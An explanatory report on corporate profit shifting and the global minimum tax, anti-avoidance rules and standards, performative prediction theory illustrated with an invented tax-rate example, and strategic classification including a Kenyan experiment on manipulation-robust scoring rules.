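That is a serious error in the American data, but it doesn't necessarily affect the global estimates. Tørsløv and colleagues used national accounts and statistics on foreign-owned firms, which they say do not count profits twice. They also added up unusually large royalties, fees and interest payments to havens and got $649 billion, close to their first figure. Their weakest assumption is that, without profit shifting, foreign firms would be about as profitable as local ones. A company with a valuable drug patent would probably be more profitable than a local shop in any country, although they found that differences in equipment, industry and research explained little of the gap in profitability.

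The tax returns Samarakoon studied also make the lowest estimates hard to accept, because the Double Irish alone held $156 billion to $190 billion of profit in 2018. But Samarakoon assumes this profit would otherwise be American. Much of it came from European customers, and Tørsløv and colleagues think high-tax European countries lose the most. In response to the double-counting criticism, Tax Justice Network's *The 500 billion dollar decision for the world Methodology note* (2026) includes a correction for dividends that companies' country-by-country reports count twice.

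### A floor under every route

Governments first tried to police the prices that related companies charge each other. Gidron and colleagues cite research suggesting that stricter enforcement mainly produced more work for tax professionals. In 2021 more than 130 countries and territories took a different approach, agreeing on a global minimum tax through the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries that coordinates tax rules. Under this tax, known as Pillar Two, a multinational with revenue of €750 million or more should pay at least 15 percent in every country where it operates. The rule's designers do not have to foresee how companies will move their profits, because profit that reaches a zero-tax country by any path is subject to the same top-up tax.

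*Pillar Two US Side-by-Side*, a guide from the accounting firm PKF Littlejohn, describes three rules that enforce the minimum. If a group earns $100 million in a country that taxes it at 5 percent, it owes roughly another $10 million, before an allowance for staff and buildings. The low-tax country can collect the money itself through a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, the parent company's country can collect it under the income inclusion rule. If neither does, other countries where the group operates can collect it under the undertaxed profits rule. The last rule gives countries a reason to join, since staying out no longer protects their companies.

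The European Union, Britain, Japan and others began applying the minimum tax in 2024, but the United States did not join and objected to other countries taxing its companies' profits. On 5 January 2026 the participating countries agreed to a "side-by-side" system. According to EY's *OECD releases 'side-by-side' arrangement exempting US multinationals* (2026), groups with American parents are exempt from the income inclusion rule and the undertaxed profits rule for financial years starting on or after 1 January 2026. They still owe domestic top-up taxes abroad, as Bloomberg Tax's *UK, EU Must Grapple With Implications of OECD Side-by-Side Deal* points out, and many former havens now charge them. The EU gave the agreement legal effect within a week, and the OECD will review the system by 2029, according to the law firm Skadden (2026).

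American companies instead face the US minimum tax on foreign profits, now 14 percent. It applies to their worldwide average rate, according to World Commerce Review's *Has the global minimum tax survived Trump?* A group with $100 million of profit taxed at 28 percent in one country and $100 million taxed at nothing in another averages 14 percent and may owe nothing more. A European group would owe a top-up of about $15 million on the untaxed $100 million. The exemption leaves American companies a reason to look for havens without a domestic top-up tax, and gives other companies some reason to want an American parent. In *The OECD's "Side-by-Side" System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, a brief for the campaign group FACT Coalition, Milin and Georges still prefer the deal to abandoning the minimum.

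The global minimum tax raised an estimated €79 billion to €109 billion in 2024, or 2.4 to 3.4 percent of worldwide corporate tax receipts, according to an OECD report described in *全球最低税首年增收超千亿美元 未影响就业与投资* (2026), a Chinese news summary from 中财网. Companies just above the €750 million threshold paid higher effective tax rates than those just below it, with no clear loss of jobs or investment. That comparison provides little evidence about the largest companies, which shift most of the profit, and companies close to the threshold have a reason to stay under it.

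### Rules and standards

The €750 million threshold is a rule in the legal sense, because a company can tell in advance which side it is on. A standard leaves more of that judgement until afterwards. For example, a speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, while a ban on driving unreasonably fast is a standard. The legal economist Louis Kaplow explained the trade-off in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). A rule takes more work to write, because legislators have to settle its details in advance, but drivers and courts can then apply it easily. Under a standard, drivers have to guess what counts as unreasonable, and courts have to decide it in each case. Kaplow concluded that rules suit behaviour that is common and much the same each time, while standards suit rare and varied cases, for which working out the details in advance would waste effort.

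David Weisbach argued in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999) that simple rules cause more trouble in tax than in most areas of law. Any simple rule gives the wrong answer for some unusual transactions, which matters little if they stay unusual, but taxpayers seek out the transactions that a rule gets wrong. Suppose a rule undertaxes one deal in a thousand by $1 million. Across 10,000 deals, it loses $10 million if nobody reacts, and $1 billion if a tenth of the taxpayers switch to that deal. Legislators then add an exception, which creates new borderline cases, and the tax code grows. Weisbach proposed keeping the rules fairly simple and adding a general standard against abusing them, so that strange transactions are no longer worth inventing.

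The American version is the economic substance doctrine, which courts developed over decades and Congress wrote into the tax code in 2010. Where the doctrine applies, a transaction counts only if it changes the taxpayer's economic position in a meaningful way apart from federal income tax and the taxpayer had a substantial non-tax purpose. If the transaction fails this test, the taxpayer owes a penalty of 20 percent of the unpaid tax, or 40 percent if they did not disclose the transaction.

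Britain's General Anti-Abuse Rule, introduced in 2013, is a standard despite its name. It covers arrangements with a tax advantage as a main purpose, but only if entering into them "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". An independent panel must give an opinion before HMRC can use it. These limits protect ordinary tax planning, but also much that people might want to stop. Under HMRC's guidance, arrangements are not abusive merely because they benefit from established international rules, such as those in tax treaties. Parliament relied on other measures against multinationals, including a separate 25 percent tax on diverted profits in 2015.

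Standards can also be slow and unpredictable. In 1992 the computer maker Compaq bought Royal Dutch shares with the right to a dividend and sold them without it about an hour later, which gave it a credit for Dutch tax on the dividend. The US Tax Court ruled in 1999 that the deal had no economic substance, but an appeals court reversed the ruling in 2001, nine years after the trade. Such uncertainty also leads honest businesses to buy legal opinions and abandon sensible deals. HMRC does not give advance clearance under the British rule, since promoters could use it to find out exactly how far they could go.

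Nobody can count the schemes that a standard deterred, so direct evidence of its effect is scarce. Disclosure rules leave more of a record. Since 2004 Britain's Disclosure of Tax Avoidance Schemes (DOTAS) rules have required promoters to describe certain schemes to HMRC, which issues a number for clients to put on their tax returns. The National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, reported in 2012 that this information had helped the government change the law and block some schemes. But promoters had disclosed more than 100 new schemes in each of the previous four years, and the auditors found no evidence that overall use of avoidance schemes had fallen. HMRC had about 41,000 open cases.

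Disclosure alerted HMRC to a scheme but didn't make it unprofitable, because clients kept the disputed money during the long case. From 2014 HMRC could demand the tax in advance from users of disclosed schemes. Its estimates of tax lost to avoidance have fallen since the mid-2000s, but the advance payments, the general standard and tougher penalties were introduced too close together for the estimates to show which of them worked.

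In the United States, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) publishes a list of transactions it regards as abusive, which participants must report. In December 2016 it listed a deal in which investors bought into a partnership that owned land, gave up the right to develop it, and deducted several times what they had paid as a charitable gift. Even so, IRS figures show annual deductions from these deals rising from about $6 billion in 2016 to about $9 billion in 2018. In 2022 the Tax Court held the listing invalid because the IRS had not first invited public comment. That December Congress largely settled the dispute with a rule that generally denies the deduction if it exceeds two and a half times the investors' stake, though promoters can still offer deductions up to that limit.

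## What does performative prediction say about rules that change behaviour?

After a legislature revises a tax, people adjust, and officials use the resulting returns to plan the next revision. A company is in the same loop when it retrains a model on data that its last model influenced. Performative prediction is a theory of this loop. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced it to machine learning. In one of its examples, a bank that predicts loan defaults charges risky-looking applicants more interest. The higher interest makes them more likely to default, so the prediction helps cause the default.

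In their notation, θ is the rule, such as the rates in a tax schedule, and z is one observation, such as a tax return. Ordinary statistics assumes that observations come from a fixed distribution. Here they come from D(θ), the distribution that appears once rule θ is in force. The function D is called the distribution map. It contains everything about how the population responds, and the planner usually doesn't know it. A loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the rule does on one observation. For a planner who wants to maximize something, the loss is that quantity with a minus sign. The performative risk of a rule is its average loss on the data that it produces:

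PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

A rule is performatively optimal if no other rule has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other rule would do better on the data that the stable rule has produced. A planner can check stability by refitting on the data in hand and seeing whether the same rule comes out. Checking optimality requires the data that each rival rule would produce, which nobody has. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, compare stable rules to echo chambers, because the evidence a planner sees never contradicts the rule, even if a better one exists.

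### One tax, revised every year

In an invented country, people report $100 billion when there is no tax, and $1 billion less for each percentage point on the rate. At rate r the tax base is therefore 100(1 − r). The planner wants revenue but also counts a cost of high rates, such as collection expenses and public anger, which grows with the square of the rate:

payoff = r × base − (k/2) r²

The number k sets how steeply the cost rises. With k = 200, a 50 percent rate costs $25 billion. Each year the planner takes last year's base as fixed and chooses the rate with the highest payoff, which is base/k, up to a maximum of 100 percent. Starting from a year without tax, the results in billions of dollars are:

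| Year | Rate | Expected payoff | Actual base | Actual payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 25% | 6.3 | 75.0 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 37.5% | 14.1 | 62.5 | 9.4 |
| 4 | 31.3% | 9.8 | 68.8 | 11.7 |
| 5 | 34.4% | 11.8 | 65.6 | 10.7 |
| Eventually | 33.3% | 11.1 | 66.7 | 11.1 |

In the second year the planner happens to choose the optimal rate, 25 percent, but then abandons it. The base has recovered to $75 billion, and if it stayed there, 37.5 percent would be better. The rate eventually settles at one third, the stable rate. The planner's forecast is then exactly right every year, but the payoff is 11 percent lower than it would be at 25 percent.

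The planner, whose rate is one third, rejected a cut to 25 percent because it would lower the payoff on the existing base of $66.7 billion from $11.1 billion to $10.4 billion. The cut would also raise the base by $8.3 billion, which adds $2.1 billion of revenue, but last year's data don't show that gain. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split any change in performative risk into these two effects. They call doing better on the existing data "learning" and moving the data somewhere more favourable "steering". Steering is harmless here, since people report more at a lower rate. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner worry more about digital platforms, which can use steering to push customers towards whatever is profitable.

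If the planner's penalty for high rates is smaller, so that k = 80, the yearly revisions never settle. From 50 percent the rate moves to 62.5, then 46.9, 66.4 and 42.0 percent, and the swings keep growing. In the eleventh year the planner sets a rate of 100 percent and the base falls to zero, which makes the best rate zero. The base then returns in full, the planner sets 100 percent again, and the cycle repeats. A stable rate of 55.6 percent exists, but a planner who revises this way would reach it only by starting there.

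### When the revisions settle

Perdomo and colleagues call this procedure repeated risk minimization, and their main theorem says when it works. The condition depends on three quantities. The sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data can move when the rule changes by one unit. They measure the movement by the earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to reshape one distribution into another, counting how much has to move and how far. The curvature, γ, is how sharply the loss bends upward as the rule moves away from its best value. The smoothness, β, limits how much the slope of the loss changes when the data change by one unit. Repeated refitting converges to a single stable rule if

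ε < γ / β

In words, people must respond to a change in the rule less strongly than the planner's own objective pulls towards a particular rule. Each refit then multiplies the remaining distance to the stable rule by at most εβ/γ. The condition takes this form in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey. The 2020 paper defined β more strictly, so that it also limited how fast the slope changes with the rule.

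In the invented country, the base falls by 100 as r goes from 0 to 1, so ε = 100. The curvature of the planner's objective is k, so γ = k. The slope of the loss is kr minus the base, so it changes by one when the base changes by one, and β = 1. The theorem therefore requires k to be above 100. With k = 200, the ratio εβ/γ is one half, and the gap between the rate and one third does halve each year, from 16.7 percentage points to 8.3 and then 4.2. With k = 80, the ratio is 1.25 and the gap grows by a quarter each year. With k = 100, a planner who starts at 30 percent alternates between 30 and 70 percent forever.

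Perdomo and colleagues also show that refitting can fail if any one of the assumptions is dropped, however mild the others are. The tax example shows why curvature is needed. Without the cost term, a planner who treats the base as fixed will always want a rate of 100 percent, because nothing in the calculation offsets the gain from a higher rate.

Convergence would matter less if the stable rule were a poor one. Their second result limits how poor it can be, in terms of distance:

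‖θ_PO − θ_PS‖ ≤ 2 L_z ε / γ

Here θ_PO is an optimal rule, θ_PS is a stable one, and L_z is the most that the loss can change when an observation changes by one unit. For the tax, L_z is the highest possible rate, which is 1. With k = 200 the bound is also 1, so the theorem guarantees only that the two rates are within 100 percentage points of each other, which is true of any two rates between 0 and 100%. The real gap is 8.3 points. With k = 2,000 the bound is 10 points and the real gap is 0.2 points. The guarantee is informative when people respond weakly compared with the planner's caution, which is also when ignoring their response does little harm.

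A planner can add caution by calculating with a k higher than the true one. If the true k is 80 and the planner uses 200, the revisions settle at a rate of 33.3 percent, where the true payoff is $17.8 billion, against $17.9 billion at the best rate of 35.7 percent. Using 180 would give the best rate exactly, because the extra 100 makes up for the response that the planner ignores. But a planner who knew to add 100 would already know how strongly people respond, and could calculate the best rate directly. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, warn that too much added caution can remove the stable rules worth finding.

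### The debt to economics

Economists had worked on much of this already. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible in principle, because a forecast with enough authority would change the outcome it predicted. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a published forecast can still come true. If the outcome changes continuously with the forecast, some forecast must equal the outcome that it causes. Performative stability extends this idea. The optimal rule corresponds to the Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader commits to a move knowing how others will respond.

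The economists of the 1950s counted a prediction as successful if it came true. But a tax planner can predict the tax base correctly every year and still set the wrong rate, as the planner at one third does. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a related reason why stable and optimal rules differ in machine learning: a model usually can't predict perfectly even when nobody reacts to it. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that a model's predictions can match the outcomes they cause in every group tested, even when the model has the highest performative risk of all those available.

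Tax economists avoid the invented planner's mistake because their top-rate formula, 1/(1 + a·e), already includes people's response through the elasticity e, so they aim directly for the optimal rate. But they have to hold something else fixed, and can make the same mistake there. *Redistributive Taxation in the Roy Model* (Rothschild and Scheuer, 2012) studies an economy with white-collar and blue-collar sectors that depend on each other. The government follows Saez's method, inferring people's skills from their observed incomes and then calculating the best tax schedule for those skills. It assumes that taxes don't affect wages, but in the model, lower taxes on high earners bring more white-collar work, which makes blue-collar workers more productive and raises their pay.

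Such a government can settle on a schedule that looks optimal each time it recalculates from its own data, although a less progressive one would be better. Rothschild and Scheuer call this a self-confirming policy equilibrium. They also explain why the government doesn't simply tax the two sectors differently: people could easily relabel their occupations. *A framework for the analysis of self-confirming policies* (Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, 2022) analyses the problem in general and applies the analysis to monetary policy, where a central bank can keep mistaken beliefs because its policy never generates the evidence against them.

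Performative prediction mostly adds results about the process of revising a rule. Its theorems cover when refitting settles, how quickly it does so, and how many rules a planner must try along the way. They apply to rules with thousands of parameters as well as to a single tax rate. The theory is less helpful for working out how strongly people will respond, which is the subject of the Lucas critique. To learn that, a planner still needs something like an elasticity, or an experiment.

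### Small changes and large responses

The convergence theorem assumes that a small change in the rule causes a small change in the data. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) argue that this assumption fails wherever someone acts on a cutoff. Schools in Wisconsin, for example, give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a threshold, and actual graduation rates jump at that threshold. A tiny change in the model can therefore move a student across the threshold and cause a large change in their chance of graduating.

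A tax notch usually doesn't break the assumption, even though the whole bill jumps there. If Pakistan had raised its 300,000-rupee threshold by 1,000 rupees, the taxpayers clustered at the old threshold could have reported up to 1,000 rupees more. A few people with higher incomes would also have dropped to the new threshold, but a smaller change would have drawn fewer of them. Incomes vary enough that these individual jumps add up to a gradual shift in reported incomes.

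The assumption is less likely to hold when many taxpayers start avoiding tax at the same rate. Suppose $80 billion of the invented country's $100 billion could be relabelled as untaxed income at a cost of 30 cents on the dollar, and that people don't respond to the tax in any other way. The base is $100 billion at rates up to 30 percent and $20 billion at higher rates. With k = 200, the planner sets 50 percent after seeing a base of $100 billion and 10 percent after seeing $20 billion, so the rate alternates between the two indefinitely, and no rate is stable. The average payoff is a loss of $3 billion a year, compared with a gain of $21 billion a year at a steady 30 percent. Perdomo and colleagues give an abstract example with the same structure, in which refitting alternates between 1 and 0.

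The modest response in Kansas suggests that real relabelling is less abrupt, because costs and knowledge differ between people. But a few very large companies accounted for most of the profit that moved to the United States when the Double Irish closed, too few for their individual decisions to average out. American owners' choice between a corporation and an S corporation also depended on which of two tax rates was lower, so a change of a few points could matter far more when the rates were close than when they were far apart. In all these cases, the sensitivity ε may be finite but still much too large for the theorem to apply.

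When εβ/γ is even slightly above 1, the theorem's limit, finding a stable rule can be hard for any method. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that the general problem is then as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary game. Computer scientists know no efficient method for that and doubt that one exists. The problem is this hard even when the objective is as simple as the planner's here and people's responses are linear. The difficulty comes from having many parameters, so with a single tax rate we can still solve for the 55.6 percent by hand.

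Farina and Perdomo showed that a planner can avoid both problems by using a mixture of rules instead of one. Their approach uses online learning methods that guarantee "no regret", meaning that over time the average loss is almost as low as that of the best fixed rule on the same data. One such method is to refit each year to all the past data instead of only last year's. Picking at random among the rules used so far then gives the planner a stable mixture. The proof makes no assumption about how people respond.

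In the country with k = 80, a planner who starts at 50 percent and fits the average of all past bases sets 62.5 percent, then 54.7, 55.3 and 55.5, so the wild swings disappear. But the rate is heading for 55.6 percent, where the payoff is $12.3 billion, when $17.9 billion is possible. Averaging does worse in the relabelling example, where the rate comes to alternate between 30 percent and slightly above it, and $80 billion leaves the tax base in the years when it is above. The average payoff approaches $9 billion, against $21 billion for a steady 30 percent. This mixture of rates is stable because no fixed rate would do better on the average base that the planner sees. Farina and Perdomo acknowledge the general problem and cite worst cases in which the stable rule is the worst rule available.

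A random tax rate would also encourage people to shift income between years, as high earners easily did in 1992 and 2010. In Farina and Perdomo's model, each person responds to the rule in force at the time, but taxpayers who knew that next year's rate might be lower would wait to take income.

Another difficulty is the number of rules that a planner has to try. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) reduce this number from a power of 1/ε to about d·log(1/ε), where d is the number of parameters and ε is now the permitted error. They prove that, when high accuracy is needed, no method can do much better in the worst case. For a tax with seven rates and an error of 1 percent, the formula gives roughly thirty schedules, though constants it leaves out could raise that number. The social media company they have in mind can release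 a few dozen models a year, but a legislature that changes its tax schedule once a year would need about thirty years. They also show that if εβ/γ is no more than 1, with ε in its earlier sense, the planner can replace the mixture with its average, a single rule that is also stable.

### Responses that build up

In the original theory, the same rule always produces the same data, whatever came before it. Tax responses do depend on the past, because people shift the timing of income around a tax change and build new arrangements over years. In 2022, Gavin Brown, Shlomi Hod and Iden Kalemaj added a simple form of dependence on the past to the theory, in which the population moves only part of the way towards its full response each period.

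Refitting is more stable when the tax base responds slowly. If the invented country's base makes half the remaining adjustment each year, the planner's rate with k = 80 no longer swings between 0 and 100 percent. It settles within a few years at the same 55.6 percent as before. In this example, slow responses hide the instability without improving the result, and a planner could easily take the steady rate as evidence that the tax is well designed.

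Farina and Perdomo's no-regret result also covers responses that depend in any way on the history of past rules, but not responses to future rules, which are common in tax. Britain's high earners took their dividends early because of a rate that had not yet taken effect, so a model of their behaviour would have to treat the announced rate as part of the rule already in force.

The data can also change for reasons unrelated to the rule. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, model the data as a mix of people's response to the rule and outside change, in proportions that can vary over time. American top incomes around the 1993 tax increase fit this description, and the two influences are still hard to separate.

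### Planners who don't know the response

Finding the optimal rule generally requires exploring the whole distribution map, even when responses are smooth, according to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026). Many methods therefore fit a mathematical model of the response and optimize the rule against it, so any error in the model carries over to the rule.

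Xue and Sun (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction*, protect against such errors by choosing the rule with the best worst-case result across responses close to the one the planner assumed. Suppose the planner with k = 200 believes that the base falls by $1 billion for each percentage point but allows for a fall of $1.5 billion. The planner then sets a rate of 20 percent instead of 25. If the base falls by $1 billion a point, the lower rate does $0.5 billion worse than 25 percent would. If it falls by $1.5 billion, the lower rate does $0.6 billion better.

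Cautious planners can still choose different rates, though. For the country whose elasticity might be 0.25, 0.5 or 1, a planner who maximized the lowest possible revenue would choose a 50 percent rate, while one who limited the loss from a wrong guess would choose 67 percent. Worst-case planning also protects only against the responses the planner thought to include. A government that allowed for companies shifting 50 percent more profit than expected would still have been unprepared for a loophole that let them shift nearly all of it. It could allow for much larger responses, but then it would set very low rates to guard against loopholes that might not exist.

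In *Trust-Region Optimization for Performative Prediction without Response Modeling*, Du, Xie and Dong (2026) optimize a rule without a model of how people respond to it. They observe that a planner usually knows the objective exactly but not how people will respond. Their method uses existing data to calculate how a nearby rule would do if nobody reacted, then briefly applies slightly different rules to measure the reaction. It combines these two results, takes a step in the best direction, and checks whether the improvement matches the prediction. If the match is good enough, it accepts the step. Otherwise it keeps the current rule and tries a smaller step.

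The planner stuck at a rate of one third would escape this way. Cutting the rate by one point costs about $0.01 billion on the old base, but the base grows by $1 billion, which brings in $0.32 billion. Repeating the procedure moves the rate towards 25 percent. In Du and colleagues' experiments, methods with a response model needed less data when the model was accurate, but their own method kept working when the model was wrong.

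The trials would be hard for a government to run, because each step needs data from the current rule, from one variation for each parameter, and from the proposed new rule. A schedule with seven rates would need nine schedules per step. The method also assumes that performative risk changes smoothly, which is not true in the relabelling example, and that people respond immediately. If taxpayers made only half their adjustment during a one-year trial, the planner with k = 80 would stop at 43.5 percent instead of 35.7. People who know that a trial is temporary may also move income out of the trial year, as they would with any temporary tax.

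A planner might run the trials in one region instead, but taxpayers there would react differently from taxpayers in the country as a whole. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, study what a planner can still conclude. In their worst case, the people in the sample behave as the model predicts, while the wider population does the opposite. They prove limits on how wrong the conclusions can be, under assumptions that include a continuous response, and illustrate them with German employment records from 1975 to 2017. In this example, a job centre predicts who is at risk of long-term unemployment and sends those people to training, which changes their chances of finding work. The more people the centre sends, the weaker the guarantee that its model will hold for the rest of the country.

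A regional tax trial could mislead in this way. Advisers have little reason to design a scheme for a few thousand taxpayers facing a new rate for two years, so the trial would mostly show the responses that people can arrange for themselves. Once the rate applied nationally, advisers could sell one scheme to many more people.

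## Can a scoring rule be built to withstand gaming?

Banks, schools and welfare offices turn facts about each person into a score, then lend, admit or pay according to it. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that children do better at school when their parents own more books. If a school chose pupils partly on that basis, parents could buy books and leave them unread.

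Hardt and colleagues describe a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Contestant reads the rule and can change their features, the recorded facts about them that the rule uses, at a cost that both players know. Jury wants to judge people correctly as they were before any changes. In the paper's units, acceptance is worth 1 and rejection −1, so a rejected Contestant will change their features to gain acceptance if doing so costs less than 2.

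The designer of a scoring rule can allow for gaming in advance. Suppose a school wants pupils whose true score is at least 50, and families will pay to add up to 10 points. If the school accepts everyone who scores at least 50, it admits pupils whose true score is as low as 40. If it raises the bar to 60, only pupils with a true score of at least 50 will reach it, so the school admits exactly the pupils it wants. But Braverman and Garg (2020) point out in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* that qualified people then have to make an extra effort to prove that they qualify.

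When a single price list covers every change, as with books, Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for finding the right bar. For arbitrary costs, they prove that finding even a nearly best rule is NP-hard, so an efficient method probably doesn't exist. The problem is harder because a rule that accepts one kind of applicant also accepts everyone who can easily imitate that kind, so the designer has to weigh combinations of choices together. Anagnostides and colleagues show that it can be hard to find even a rule that no small change would improve.

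Hardt and colleagues also tried their method on spam from a Brazilian social network, where it beat a standard classifier even when their assumptions about how hard it was for spammers to adapt were somewhat wrong. But they simulated the spammers' response, so the method was not tested against real people adapting to it.

### One clue that is cheap to fake and one that is costly

A hypothetical fund wants to give each market trader a grant equal to one month's sales. Half the traders sell $100 a month and half sell $300. The fund can see each trader's mobile money deposits, which exactly matched sales before the scheme began. It can also send an inspector, whose estimate of monthly sales is always off by $100 and is equally likely to be too high or too low.

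Fooling the inspector would cost a trader more than the grant. Deposits are cheap to fake, because a trader can withdraw money and pay it in again, and half the traders of each size know how to do this. The cost in fees and effort rises faster than the amount faked, so adding $100 of deposits costs $25 and adding $200 costs $100.

In the old data, deposits predict the right grant perfectly, so a fund that fits its rule to those data pays a dollar for each dollar deposited and ignores the inspector. At that rate, traders who know how to fake deposits add $200 to theirs, and a small trader who does so has the same deposits as a large trader who doesn't. The fund overpays every faker by $200. If it then cuts all grants by $100 to stay within its budget, every grant is wrong by $100, the same error as if it had given everyone $200.

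The table compares this rule with three others. Each includes a fixed amount that keeps the average grant at $200. The typical error is the square root of the average squared error, so large mistakes count for more.

| How the fund chooses the weights | Weight on deposits | Weight on inspector | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the old data | 1 | 0 | $100 |
| Uses only the inspector | 0 | 0.50 | $71 |
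| Refits every year until the weights settle | 0.59 | 0.21 | $45 |
| Allows for faking in advance | 0.50 | 0.25 | $43 |

The rule should still use deposits, because they help predict sales even when half the traders inflate them. The best rule halves the weight on deposits and gives the inspector more weight than the old data would have justified. A faker now adds only $100 to deposits and gets $50 more than an honest trader with the same sales, down from $200 more.

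### Committing to use less of the data

The last two rows differ because of a result that Frankel and Kartik (2019) prove in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*. In their model, a person's observed behaviour is their natural behaviour plus gaming, which grows with the weight the designer puts on the observed behaviour. People also differ in how easily they can game, so a high figure may come from someone who deserves it or someone who is good at faking.

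In their illustration, a designer who ignores gaming uses a weight of 1. Repeated refitting settles at 0.7, the performatively stable weight, but the best weight might be 0.6. Once the designer uses 0.6, people game less, the data become more reliable, and a new regression gives a weight of 0.75. The designer has to ignore that result and keep the weight at 0.6.

A small cut from the settled weight helps, as it did for the planner stuck at a tax rate of one third, because it does almost no harm on the existing data and improves the data that follow. The fund would be tempted to undo such a cut. With weights of 0.50 on deposits and 0.25 on the inspector, the weights that best fit its newest data are 0.67 and 0.17, which appear to lower the typical error from $43 to $41. If the fund adopts them, traders fake more and the error rises to $50.

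Keeping such a promise is hard for a designer with competitors. A bank that underuses credit data is at a disadvantage to banks that don't, so Frankel and Kartik expect competitive markets to end up at the settled weight. They suggest that a government could improve on that weight.

Statisticians already shrink weights for a different reason, which is that a rule fitted to a small sample picks up accidents of that sample. Penalized regression guards against this by penalizing large weights. Ridge regression penalizes the square of each weight. Lasso penalizes its size, which often pushes small weights to exactly zero. Hennessy and Goodhart found that these penalties match the distortion from gaming under certain costs of faking. If those costs rise with the square of the amount faked, people fake in proportion to the weight. The score rises by the amount faked times the weight, so the rise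 is proportional to the weight squared, as in ridge. In the fund's case, the rise is $200 at a weight of 1 and $50 at a half. If costs are so steep that people can shift a feature only by a fixed amount, the rise is proportional to the weight itself, as in lasso.

Hennessy and Goodhart also propose testing each candidate rule on training data altered as people would alter them under that rule. Frankel and Kartik note that most of Hennessy and Goodhart's analysis covers cases where a designer who accounts for manipulation properly loses no information. If every trader added $200 of deposits, the fund could subtract $200 and know everyone's sales. But only half of the fund's traders do this, so subtracting $200 from every total would not work.

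An ordinary penalty also doesn't account for how easy each feature is to fake. Lasso fitted to the fund's old data would keep the feature based on deposits and drop the one based on the inspector.

### An experiment in Kenya

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, tested a rule of this kind on people who could game it. They modelled their experiment on digital credit, small loans that phone apps grant based on how applicants use their phones. About 27 percent of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding at the time. Borrowers game these apps. One swindler used 30 SIM cards over several months to work out a lender's formula, then took $30,000 in a day and vanished.

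The researchers began the trial in July 2019 with the Busara Center for Behavioral Economics in Nairobi, according to the AEA RCT Registry's *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2019). They installed an app on the phones of 1,557 people that recorded more than 1,000 measures of phone use, such as the timing of calls and texts, but not what people said or wrote. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending, so they paid participants instead. Everyone got a base payment, usually 100 shillings (about $1), for uploading a week's data, plus whatever they earned from a weekly "challenge".

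In some weeks the challenge had no requirements, which showed how people normally used their phones. In others it paid for one behaviour, such as 12 shillings for each incoming call. The researchers chose the behaviour and the price at random, so they could attribute any change to the payment. Each extra cent per text led people to send about 25 more texts a week, though the margin of error was wide. An extra cent for each person called during working hours raised the number of people called by only half a person. Payments for missed incoming calls also increased texting, presumably because participants asked friends to ring them.

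From these responses the researchers estimated how costly each behaviour was to change, using the formula

x* = x + β / c

Here x is a person's usual weekly amount, β is the payment for each unit, and c measures how fast the cost rises as the person moves away from the usual amount. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025), the revised version of the study, estimates c at 0.035 for texts sent and 0.48 for calls made, so a payment of one cent per unit should add about 29 texts but only two calls. People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as people at the 10th. People who reported advanced technical skills had an advantage of only 9 percent, so most of the difference came from things the researchers couldn't observe.

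People might also have found cleverer methods over time, so the researchers asked focus groups for the best ways to change each behaviour and discussed those methods with every participant at enrolment.

The final challenges offered up to 1,000 shillings "if the Sensing app guesses you are a high-income earner", or for seeming intelligent, among other targets. An ordinary rule, fitted by lasso to normal behaviour, set some of the payments. A robust rule, fitted to the behaviour that the cost estimates predicted, set the others. For income, the two rules paid these amounts in cents for each action:

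| Behaviour | Ordinary rule | Robust rule | Cost c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls made | +0.63 | +0.54 | 0.48 |
| Texts sent | −0.40 | −0.11 | 0.035 |
| Texts received | +0.07 | 0 | 0.037 |
| Texts in the evening | 0 | −0.12 | 0.057 |

The robust rule moved weight away from texting, which was cheap to change, and kept most of it on calls. Some participants learned only the target. Others saw the formula in plain words and had a calculator that showed what each change would earn them. The typical error, meaning the gap between what the rule paid and what the person's true characteristics called for, was as follows across all targets:

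| | Ordinary rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Participants knew only the target | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Participants knew the formula | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the formula made the ordinary rule 23 percent less accurate. Disclosing it and also switching to the robust rule would reduce accuracy by only 9.3 percent. Once people knew the formula, the robust rule's error was 11 percent lower than the ordinary rule's, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021). For the income target alone, the errors were $3.68 and $3.48, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

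This is good evidence that measuring costs in advance reduces the damage from gaming, but not that either rule was good at finding high earners. Phone use explained less than 3 percent of the variation in income, so paying everyone the same amount would have been nearly as accurate as the secret rule. The cost model forecast the error of the disclosed robust rule well, at $4.02, but forecast $7.78 for the ordinary rule, far above the actual $4.64. Participants also had a week to respond and a few dollars at stake, whereas the man with 30 SIM cards had months and $30,000 at stake.

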